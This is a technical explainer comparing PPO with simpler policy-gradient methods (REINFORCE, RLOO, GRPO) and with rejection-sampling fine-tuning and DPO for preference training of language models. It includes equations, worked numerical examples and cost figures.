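# PPO compared with simpler policy-gradient and offline preference methods for aligning language models

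## The training problem and the dispute over PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a system by letting it act, scoring the results and making high-scoring actions more likely. OpenAI researchers published it in 2017, and it became the first standard algorithm for training language models on human preferences. PPO takes a lot of computation and is hard to tune. Researchers have since proposed simpler methods that each drop some of its parts, and still disagree about whether those parts matter.

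### From imitation to preferences

A language model trained only on web text continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows an untuned Llama model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continuing with unrelated fragments of web pages. The usual first fix is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this with about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became the template.

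Imitation training gives a model answers to copy but doesn't teach it which of two decent answers is better. For example, Lambert's book includes the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. Another is a formatted plan with steps for tonight and daily habits. Few people could write the ideal answer, but most can say which of these two they prefer. That choice, stored with the prompt and both answers, is a preference pair. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, and the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

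A reward model is a network that learns from such pairs to give any answer a score. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ for prompt $x$ depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

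If the sleep plan scores one point more than the single sentence, the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to the plan. A two-point gap predicts 88%. Training then minimizes the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer the labeler chose. A two-point gap in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13, so the network learns mostly from pairs it gets wrong. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand: they shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

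### The objective

In reinforcement learning terms the language model is now a policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. One complete response generated for training is a rollout. The obvious goal is a policy whose rollouts score highly, but a reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and it has seen only certain kinds of text. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

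$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. For a single response, the penalty subtracts β times this log ratio from the score. If the sleep plan scores 2.0 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it, the log ratio is about 3, so the net reward is 1.85 with β at 0.05 and 0.5 with β at 0.5.

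Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few stock responses and to keep the text within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They found β awkward to set, because runs that differed only in random seed could end at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance.

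This objective has an exact solution, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states alongside the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and shifts them toward high-scoring responses. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one scores a point more, then at β = 0.5 the best policy produces the higher-scoring answer about seven times as often as the other. Calculating the policy's exact probabilities requires $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute. The solution therefore gives no practical way to reach the best policy, and much of the dispute over PPO is about how to reach it.

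Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check whether a math answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. The result of this check is a verifiable reward. Lambert notes that many developers who train on such rewards switch off the KL penalty.

### Online, offline and on-policy

In online training, the policy generates new answers to the sleep question throughout training and learns from the reward model's scores for them. In offline training, the policy learns only from a fixed dataset, such as the two answers from the book and the label marking which one won. On-policy training is the strictest form of online training, in which every update uses answers from the current version of the policy.

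PPO is online but usually not quite on-policy. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of responses, so after the first update the policy was learning from responses that a slightly older version had generated.

Older papers use "online" and "offline" differently. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, "online" means collecting fresh human labels during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels to one trained with older labels 71% of the time. Both policies used PPO and learned from newly generated responses, and only the age of the reward model's data differed. The result is therefore not evidence against offline methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on preference pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, use "offline" to mean gathering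 labels in large batches, and they also trained with PPO.

### How PPO reached language models, and what it costs

PPO first became known for training agents to play video games and control simulated robots. OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five, which mastered the team game Dota 2. Ziegler and colleagues then applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and Stiennon and colleagues to summarization models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI later used it to train InstructGPT to follow general instructions. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it said it had trained with the same methods, many groups took PPO as their starting point.

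PPO is complicated to run. *HetRL* (2025) divides one step of it into six tasks. The policy generates an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic predicts the final reward at each token of the answer. PPO then updates the policy and the critic.

PPO uses a critic because the reward model scores only the finished text. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) gives an example in which the end-of-text token receives the reward model's score of 4.5 and every earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty. The critic predicts the eventual reward at each token, which lets PPO credit the part of the answer where the prediction rose. Stiennon and colleagues made the critic a separate network because, when it shared parameters with the policy, its early updates damaged what the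 policy had learned in pretraining.

PPO can hold four large models in memory at once: the policy, reference model, critic and reward model. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) put its memory use at more than three times that of supervised fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they estimated that PPO would need about 220 gigabytes per graphics card, but their cards held only 80. They did not run full PPO, citing its extreme cost, and tested a variant that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

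PPO's four models need different amounts of memory. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) count 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training, which needs gradients and optimizer state as well as weights, and 2 bytes for a frozen one. If all four models are the same size, the total is 36 bytes per parameter, or 20 without the critic. The critic added much less in InstructGPT, which paired a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and initialized the critic from that reward model. A full-size critic takes up half the memory when a team trains on verifiable rewards with no KL penalty, because that setup needs neither a reward model nor a reference model.

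Time is the other large expense. Li and colleagues timed PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model doing math, in just that two-model arrangement. A typical step took 582 seconds:

| Part of the step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Generating responses | 181 |
| Updating the policy | 160 |
| Updating the critic | 151 |
| Running the critic to get its predictions | 38 |
| Everything else | about 50 |

Removing the critic would shorten each PPO training step by roughly a third. Generating responses takes nearly another third, which only offline methods avoid. These shares depend on the task, and generation takes up most of the step as responses get longer.

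Finally, PPO has more settings to tune than DPO. *REBEL* (2024) lists those used for each algorithm in its experiments on summarizing Reddit posts. Beyond the batch size, learning rate and schedule that every method needs, PPO had six: the KL coefficient, the clip ratio, the discount factor, the critic's weight in the loss, the number of passes over each batch, and λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic's predictions. DPO had one, β. PPO's settings also interact, so a poor result may reflect the tuning more than the algorithm.

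### Three questions in one dispute

"Is PPO worth it?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The simpler online methods drop the critic and compare each response with an average reward instead. According to Li and colleagues, researchers made this change because a critic takes a lot of compute and because they judged its predictions too unreliable to justify using one. Other groups have tried to repair the critic, for example by training it before the policy starts to learn. The choice depends on whether estimating which part of a response went well justifies adding a second network that may get it wrong. A critic may add little for a short answer about sleep, but it is more likely to be useful for a long proof with one bad step.

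Once a token's probability has moved past a set ratio within one batch, PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change it further. Clipping measures distance from the version of the policy that wrote the current batch, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from the frozen starting model throughout training. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that PPO's cautious updates suited its original setting, where a policy starts from random behavior and a bad update can wreck it. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so they expect destructive updates to be rare. Sun (2023), however, says in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* that PPO is more stable than older methods that reuse stale data because its updates are cautious and its data is nearly on-policy. The two views are compatible if the danger comes from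 reusing data. With a single update per batch, the recipe Li and colleagues settled on, the policy has not yet moved when the update happens, so clipping has no effect.

Sun describes the general weakness of offline learning: the data come from one policy, but the trained policy has to handle situations that its own choices create. Suppose a model drifts toward recommending sleep supplements, and no answer in the dataset mentions them. Offline training then has no label that discourages the habit. Online training, which uses fresh responses from the model, would at least produce such answers and score them. This helps only if the reward model scores them sensibly, and the reward model was also trained on a limited set of answers.

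REINFORCE is the oldest and simplest policy-gradient method. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) generate several responses to each prompt and compare them with one another. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the best of several responses and trains the model to imitate it. Iterative DPO repeats DPO on new preference pairs.

| Method | Responses | Critic | Clipping | Reward model or checker |
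|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fresh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO | Fresh, in groups | No, group average | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO | Fresh, in groups | No, average of the others | No | Yes |
| REINFORCE | Fresh | No, simple average | No | Yes |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Fresh, best kept | No | No | Yes |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh pairs, in rounds | No | No | Yes, to label pairs |
| DPO | Fixed pairs | No | No | No |

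PPO and DPO differ in every column, so if one beats the other, the result alone does not show whether the critic, the clipping or the fresh responses caused the difference. Comparing PPO with GRPO is a much better way to judge the critic's effect. The rows describe conventions more than fixed designs, and Lambert points out that nothing prevents adding PPO's clipping to RLOO.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

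Proofs can show that two methods have the same best policy, or that one of them must fail under certain conditions. But they usually assume plenty of data or perfect optimization, and real training runs have neither.

The most direct way to test one part of PPO is to remove it and leave the rest unchanged. The results cover only the models and tasks tested, so a critic that adds nothing on short chat replies might still be worth including on long agent tasks.

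Head-to-head tests compare whole recipes, which helps developers choose between them but reveals little about why one does better. The results can also mislead if the experimenters tuned their preferred recipe more than its rival. Large sweeps reduce that risk by running many algorithms under common conditions, but they tend to use smaller models because so many runs require a lot of compute. A single result from any of these experiments deserves caution. Lambert warns that published findings in this field are often noisy and hard to reproduce in other settings, and advises reading several papers on each topic.

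Developers' training recipes show what worked at full scale, with real budgets at stake. But a company may choose an algorithm because its engineers already have the code or because memory is limited, and recipes rarely include a comparison run using the alternative.

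## How PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO turn rewards into updates

PPO, REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all make a response more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. They differ in how they estimate the expected score and in how far they let the policy move on a single batch of responses.

### The REINFORCE gradient

Write $\theta$ for the policy's weights and $R(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The expected reward is a sum over every possible response:

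$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

Training needs the gradient of this sum, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises $J$ fastest. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

No computer can add up a term for every possible response. Sampling doesn't help yet either, because a sample average can only estimate a sum in which each term carries the probability of its response. The identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is the chain rule for the logarithm rearranged, supplies the missing factor:

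$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient is now an average over responses sampled from the policy, so a batch of rollouts gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is right on average. The factor $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make response $y$ more likely, and the reward sets the size of the step. A language model produces one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which the network can calculate in one pass.

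Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. Lambert explains that the name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the eligibility is $\nabla\log\pi$, and the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline.

### What a baseline does

Without a baseline, the updates are very noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones. The policy still improves on average, because good responses get larger pushes and the probabilities must sum to one. But a small batch may contain mostly bad responses, and the update then makes those more likely.

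Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward reduces this noise and leaves the average update as it was, because the subtracted term averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The argument requires $b$ to be the same whichever response the policy writes. It may still depend on the prompt.

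Suppose a policy has only two possible answers, which earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. It has a single weight $\theta$ and picks the first answer with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, currently one half. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for the first answer and −0.5 for the second. Without a baseline, sampling the first answer gives an update of 0.45, and sampling the second gives −0.25, which moves probability toward the worse answer. The average update is 0.10. Subtracting a baseline of 0.7 from the rewards makes both updates exactly 0.10, which removes the noise without changing the average.

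For plain REINFORCE, Ahmadian and colleagues use the moving average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline. This takes almost no computation, but the baseline doesn't depend on the prompt. Suppose rewards average 0.5 overall, but the policy usually earns 0.1 on a hard question. A response that earns 0.4 on that question is a big improvement, but the update would make it less likely because its reward is below the baseline.

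### RLOO

RLOO gives each prompt its own baseline. The policy writes $k$ responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each one is its reward minus the mean reward of the others:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

Suppose four responses to the sleep question score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The last three average 0.37, so the first has an advantage of 0.53. The other advantages, computed the same way, are 0, −0.13 and −0.40. The second response produces no update because the other three also average 0.5.

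Leaving out a response's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof above requires. In practice this hardly matters. Lambert shows that RLOO's advantage equals the reward minus the mean of the whole group, multiplied by $k/(k-1)$. Using the whole group's mean would therefore shrink every advantage to the same fraction of its size, here three quarters, which a higher learning rate would offset.

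RLOO has a better baseline but takes more time to generate responses, since it needs at least two for every prompt. It also uses all of those responses in the update.

### GRPO and the division by the standard deviation

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, dropped PPO's critic to save memory and computation, and because a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

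$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

The division makes little difference to a group with well-separated rewards and a large one to a group whose rewards are nearly equal:

| Group | Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1.57 |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
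| | 0.4 | −0.13 | −0.39 |
| | 0.2 | −0.40 | −1.18 |
| Nearly tied | 0.52 | 0.03 | 1.41 |
| | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.48 | −0.03 | −1.41 |

The best response's RLOO advantage is a twentieth as large in the second group as in the first. Its GRPO advantage is only a tenth smaller, because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives every group the same spread. If the scores come from a reward model, a gap this small may be noise. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose the response scoring 0.52 over the one scoring 0.48 only 51% of the time. GRPO gives that gap about as much weight as the gap between 0.9 and 0.2, for which the model predicts 67%.

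The definition of the standard deviation also varies. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses, as in the table. The sample code in Lambert's book divides by that number minus one, which changes the 1.57 to 1.36.

One argument for the division is that it removes the scale of the reward, so one learning rate can work for scores between 0 and 1 and for scores between −10 and 10. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, also credits the division with keeping the training signal reliable when rewards are sparse.

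The trade-off is different with right-or-wrong rewards, where noise in the scores is less of a concern. Suppose a policy attempts a math question eight times and gets it right once. GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If it gets four right, the advantages are 1 and −1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes this as a difficulty bias, in which questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved get more weight than they would under the original objective. It proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops the division by the standard deviation and uses only the reward minus the group mean, which is the same as RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor.

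Even with this bias, the question solved half the time has more influence than the question solved once in eight attempts, as measured by the average absolute size of their advantages. With GRPO, the averages are 1 and 0.66, a ratio of 1.5. Without the division by the standard deviation, they are 0.50 and 0.22, a ratio of 2.3. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than prompts with even odds, but this is true only of the rare response, such as the one correct answer in eight. In general, the average is twice the group's standard deviation with the division and twice the square of the standard deviation without it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds its account of these methods around the standard deviation.

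Which weighting is better depends on how much a rare success should count. Lambert points out that dropping the division by the standard deviation gives less weight to the hardest problems, where one correct response among many failures may be the most useful signal in the batch. A group in which all rewards are equal provides no learning signal in either version, since every reward then equals the mean. GRPO's formula would divide zero by zero in that case, so programmers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation or skip the group.

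GRPO also weights tokens by response length, because it averages the update over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. If two wrong answers have the same advantage and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the short answer gets ten times the weight. Long wrong answers therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, which lets wrong answers grow longer. Among correct answers, GRPO favors short ones because it reinforces each of their tokens more strongly. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum length allowed, instead of the response's length, so every token counts equally.

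Some PPO implementations also have this length effect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports the same averaging in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although PPO's published formula does not include it. Experiments that use one of these implementations therefore test PPO with a length bias that the algorithm itself does not have.

### PPO's ratio and clipping

All the formulas so far assume that the current policy wrote the responses. After one update that is no longer true, yet discarding a batch after a single update is wasteful when generation takes so long. PPO makes several updates from each batch. To do this it compares the current policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that wrote the batch, at every token:

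$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

$y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before token $t$. If the current policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to choose a token, that token's advantage is multiplied by 1.2. At the first update every ratio is 1, so maximizing $\rho_t A_t$ gives the same gradient as REINFORCE with advantage $A_t$. The ratio corrects for the choice of each token but not for the tokens before it, which also came from the old policy, so the correction gets worse as the two policies differ more.

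Nothing in $\rho_t A_t$ stops the optimizer from raising a good token's ratio further and further on the strength of one sampled response. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping the ratio:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value that did best in their tests, there are four ways for a token to be outside the range:

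| Advantage | Ratio | $\rho_t A_t$ | Clipped version | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 (clipped) | No further push up |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Push up continues |
| −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.32 (clipped) | No further push down |
| −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.52 | Push down continues |

When the clipped term is the smaller one, the objective no longer changes with the ratio, so its gradient is zero. This happens only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors. If it has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the update can still correct it.

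Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio further outside the clipping range, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that PPO puts no hard bound on the ratio or the KL divergence. All tokens share the same weights, so an update meant for one token can push another token's ratio well past the clipping threshold of 1.2.

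Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with nothing limiting the updates. The second average was negative because of one task, in which the policy became much worse than random. Replacing clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies gave an average of 0.74 at best. All these policies were tiny networks starting from random weights, so the result does not show whether a fine-tuned language model needs the same limits on its updates.

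### The critic and GAE

A group average cannot tell the good parts of a response from the bad ones, whereas PPO's critic $V$ revises its prediction after every token. Write $V_t$ for the prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ for the reward that arrives with that token. The change in outlook at token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

with $V$ set to zero after the last token. Versions of this formula for robots and games multiply $V_{t+1}$ by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that later rewards count less. Language model training almost always sets the factor to 1, because the reward is for the response as a whole.

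Suppose a two-token response receives a reward of 0.9, and the critic predicts 0.5 before the first token and 0.7 before the second. Without the KL penalty, the first token receives no reward, so $\delta_1 = 0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. The second token receives the final reward, so $\delta_2 = 0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) combines these changes into one advantage per token, giving less weight to changes further ahead:

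$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that token. For the first token, this is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With λ = 0, only the immediate change counts, so the first token's advantage is 0.2. At λ = 0.95, which Lambert gives as a common default for language models, it is 0.39. The second token's advantage is 0.2 for every λ because no token follows it.

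A low λ gives little weight to what happened later. The final reward depends on every token still to come, and much of that variation is luck unrelated to the current token. Relying on the critic's next prediction, known as bootstrapping, removes this noise but makes the update depend on the critic's accuracy. Suppose the critic had wrongly predicted 0.3 before the second token. At λ = 0, the first token's advantage would then be −0.2, and training would discourage a token that led to a good response. At λ = 1, the advantage would still be 0.4.

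Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analyzed this trade-off in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the average update is correct however bad the critic is, because the critic serves only as a baseline. With a lower λ, errors in the critic bias the update. They regarded bias as more serious than noise because more samples average out only the noise, and a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. They still found intermediate values of λ useful in their simulated robots.

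The effect of a given λ depends on the length of the response. The final reward enters the advantage of an earlier token with weight λ raised to the number of tokens between them. At λ = 0.95 and a distance of 100 tokens, that weight is about 0.6%. The updates for early tokens in a long chain of reasoning therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions rather than on the final reward.

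PPO trains the critic alongside the policy by minimizing the squared error between its prediction and a target:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_t - \hat R_t)^2\big], \qquad \hat R_t = A_t + V_t^{\text{old}}$$

where $V_t^{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction when PPO collected the batch. In the two-token example with λ = 1, the target before the first token is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is the actual reward. With λ = 0 it is 0.7, which is only the critic's own next prediction. Some programs also clip the critic's loss to stop its predictions from jumping. Shen and colleagues treat this as an optional stabilizer that many implementations leave out.

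### One action or many

PPO treats writing a response as a Markov decision process, in which each token is an action and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. RLOO treats it as a bandit problem, in which the entire response is a single action with a single reward.

The same responses count as good in both views, and a response's log-probability is still the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In practice, the views differ in how much credit each token gets. In the whole-response view, every token of the response that scored 0.9 gets the same advantage of 0.53, including filler words and any bad advice it contains. Some of these errors cancel over many responses, because filler words also appear in poor responses. With a critic, the two tokens in the earlier example can get different advantages, 0.4 and 0.2.

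Ahmadian and colleagues argue that treating each token as a separate action is unnecessary here. Only the finished text receives a real reward, and the critic's values for unfinished text are estimates. The environment also adds no uncertainty, because choosing a token just appends it to the text. Their argument is weaker for agents that run code or search the web, because these agents get new information between decisions. Lambert expects tools from traditional reinforcement learning, such as discounting, to become relevant again for such agents.

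GRPO mixes the two views. It calculates one advantage per response but applies PPO's ratio and clipping to each token separately.

### Where the KL penalty enters

PPO usually applies the KL penalty per token by adding $-\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$ to each token's reward. Since GAE carries later rewards back to earlier tokens, it can lower an early token's advantage if that token steers the response toward text that the reference model would rarely generate. RLOO sums the penalty over the whole response and subtracts the total from the score before comparing responses.

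These methods treat the penalty as a constant when computing the gradient, although it depends on the policy's weights. The term this omits, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline adds no bias.

GRPO leaves the reward alone and subtracts the penalty from the objective as a separate term. *DeepSeekMath* explains that this avoids complicating the advantages. If the penalty were part of the reward, the division by the standard deviation would rescale it too, and its strength would vary from one group to the next. GRPO estimates the penalty at each token as

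$$q - \log q - 1, \qquad q = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

This quantity is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 if the policy is twice as likely as the reference model to choose the token, and 0.31 if the policy is half as likely. The plain log ratio is 0.69 and −0.69 in the same two cases. Both estimates average to the KL divergence, but the first is never negative on a single token, so it is usually less noisy.

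For one token, the gradient of GRPO's KL penalty is $(1-q)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, where $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. Averaged over the policy's choices, this is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, whereas the standard objective uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. GRPO's penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model, but the best policy under it differs slightly from the best policy under the standard objective. Setting β to zero removes the penalty and, with it, this difference.

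### GRPO as PPO without a critic

The full GRPO objective combines the group advantages with PPO's clipping. For response $i$, which has $T_i$ tokens, it is

$$J_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(c_{i,t}-\beta\,(q_{i,t}-\log q_{i,t}-1)\Big)$$

where $c_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term, calculated with the group advantage $A_i$ at every token. Training maximizes the average of $J_i$ over all the responses in the batch. Shen and colleagues describe GRPO as a "purely reward-side substitution", because it changes how PPO calculates advantages and keeps the ratio and the clipping. An experiment that compares GRPO with PPO is therefore mainly a test of the critic. The test is not perfectly clean, since GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and moves the KL penalty. It usually generates more responses per prompt as well. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each question.

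RLOO differs from PPO in two ways, since it drops both the critic and the clipping. If PPO makes only one update per batch, its clipping has no effect, and only the critic separates the two methods. *DeepSeekMath* also made one update per batch when it introduced GRPO, so clipping had no effect there either. Other teams do depend on clipping. The DAPO recipe, according to Lambert, makes 16 updates per batch.

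Several later methods change a few terms of these formulas. REINFORCE++ keeps plain REINFORCE but uses a single baseline for all prompts and normalizes the advantages. DAPO, whose full objective appears in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), raises the upper clipping bound, usually to 1.28, and leaves the lower one at 0.8. With a bound of 1.2, the update stops raising a token of 1% probability once it reaches 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its bound, so the change mainly helps unlikely tokens. DAPO also trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong responses, gives every token in a group equal weight and drops the KL penalty. GSPO replaces the token ratios in each response with their geometric mean, so that clipping, like the reward, applies to the whole response. CISPO keeps a ratio for each token but uses the clipped ratio as a fixed weight on the REINFORCE gradient, so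 a token past the bound still contributes to the update, whereas PPO and GRPO would drop it.

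## How rejection sampling and DPO work, and what proofs say about them

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and DPO both replace policy-gradient updates with ordinary supervised training. Rejection sampling trains the policy to imitate its own best responses, while DPO fits preference pairs directly. DPO also has an exact mathematical link to the KL-penalized objective that PPO optimizes, though theorists disagree about how much of that link holds in practice.

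### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, repeat three steps until the reward stops rising:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the current policy write $K$ responses to each.
2. Score the responses with the reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the policy on the kept responses, just as if people had written them.

The steps run one after another, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. The settings are the batch size, the sampling temperature, $K$, and an optional KL coefficient β. If the KL coefficient is used, the method subtracts β times the log ratio from each score before ranking. ReST, a similar method from Google DeepMind, keeps every response above a score threshold and raises the threshold over several rounds of fine-tuning.

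Imitating a response means raising its log-probability, so the first update on a group of responses is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x), \qquad w_i = 1 \text{ for the best response and } 0 \text{ for the rest}$$

This is the REINFORCE gradient with a weight in place of the advantage. For the four sleep answers in the RLOO example, RAFT's weights are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

RAFT never directly lowers the probability of a bad response. With $K = 4$, subtracting a constant baseline of $1/K$ changes the weights from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, but leaves the average update unchanged. Leaving out the negative weights therefore makes the update noisier but does not bias it, at least for the first update on fresh responses.

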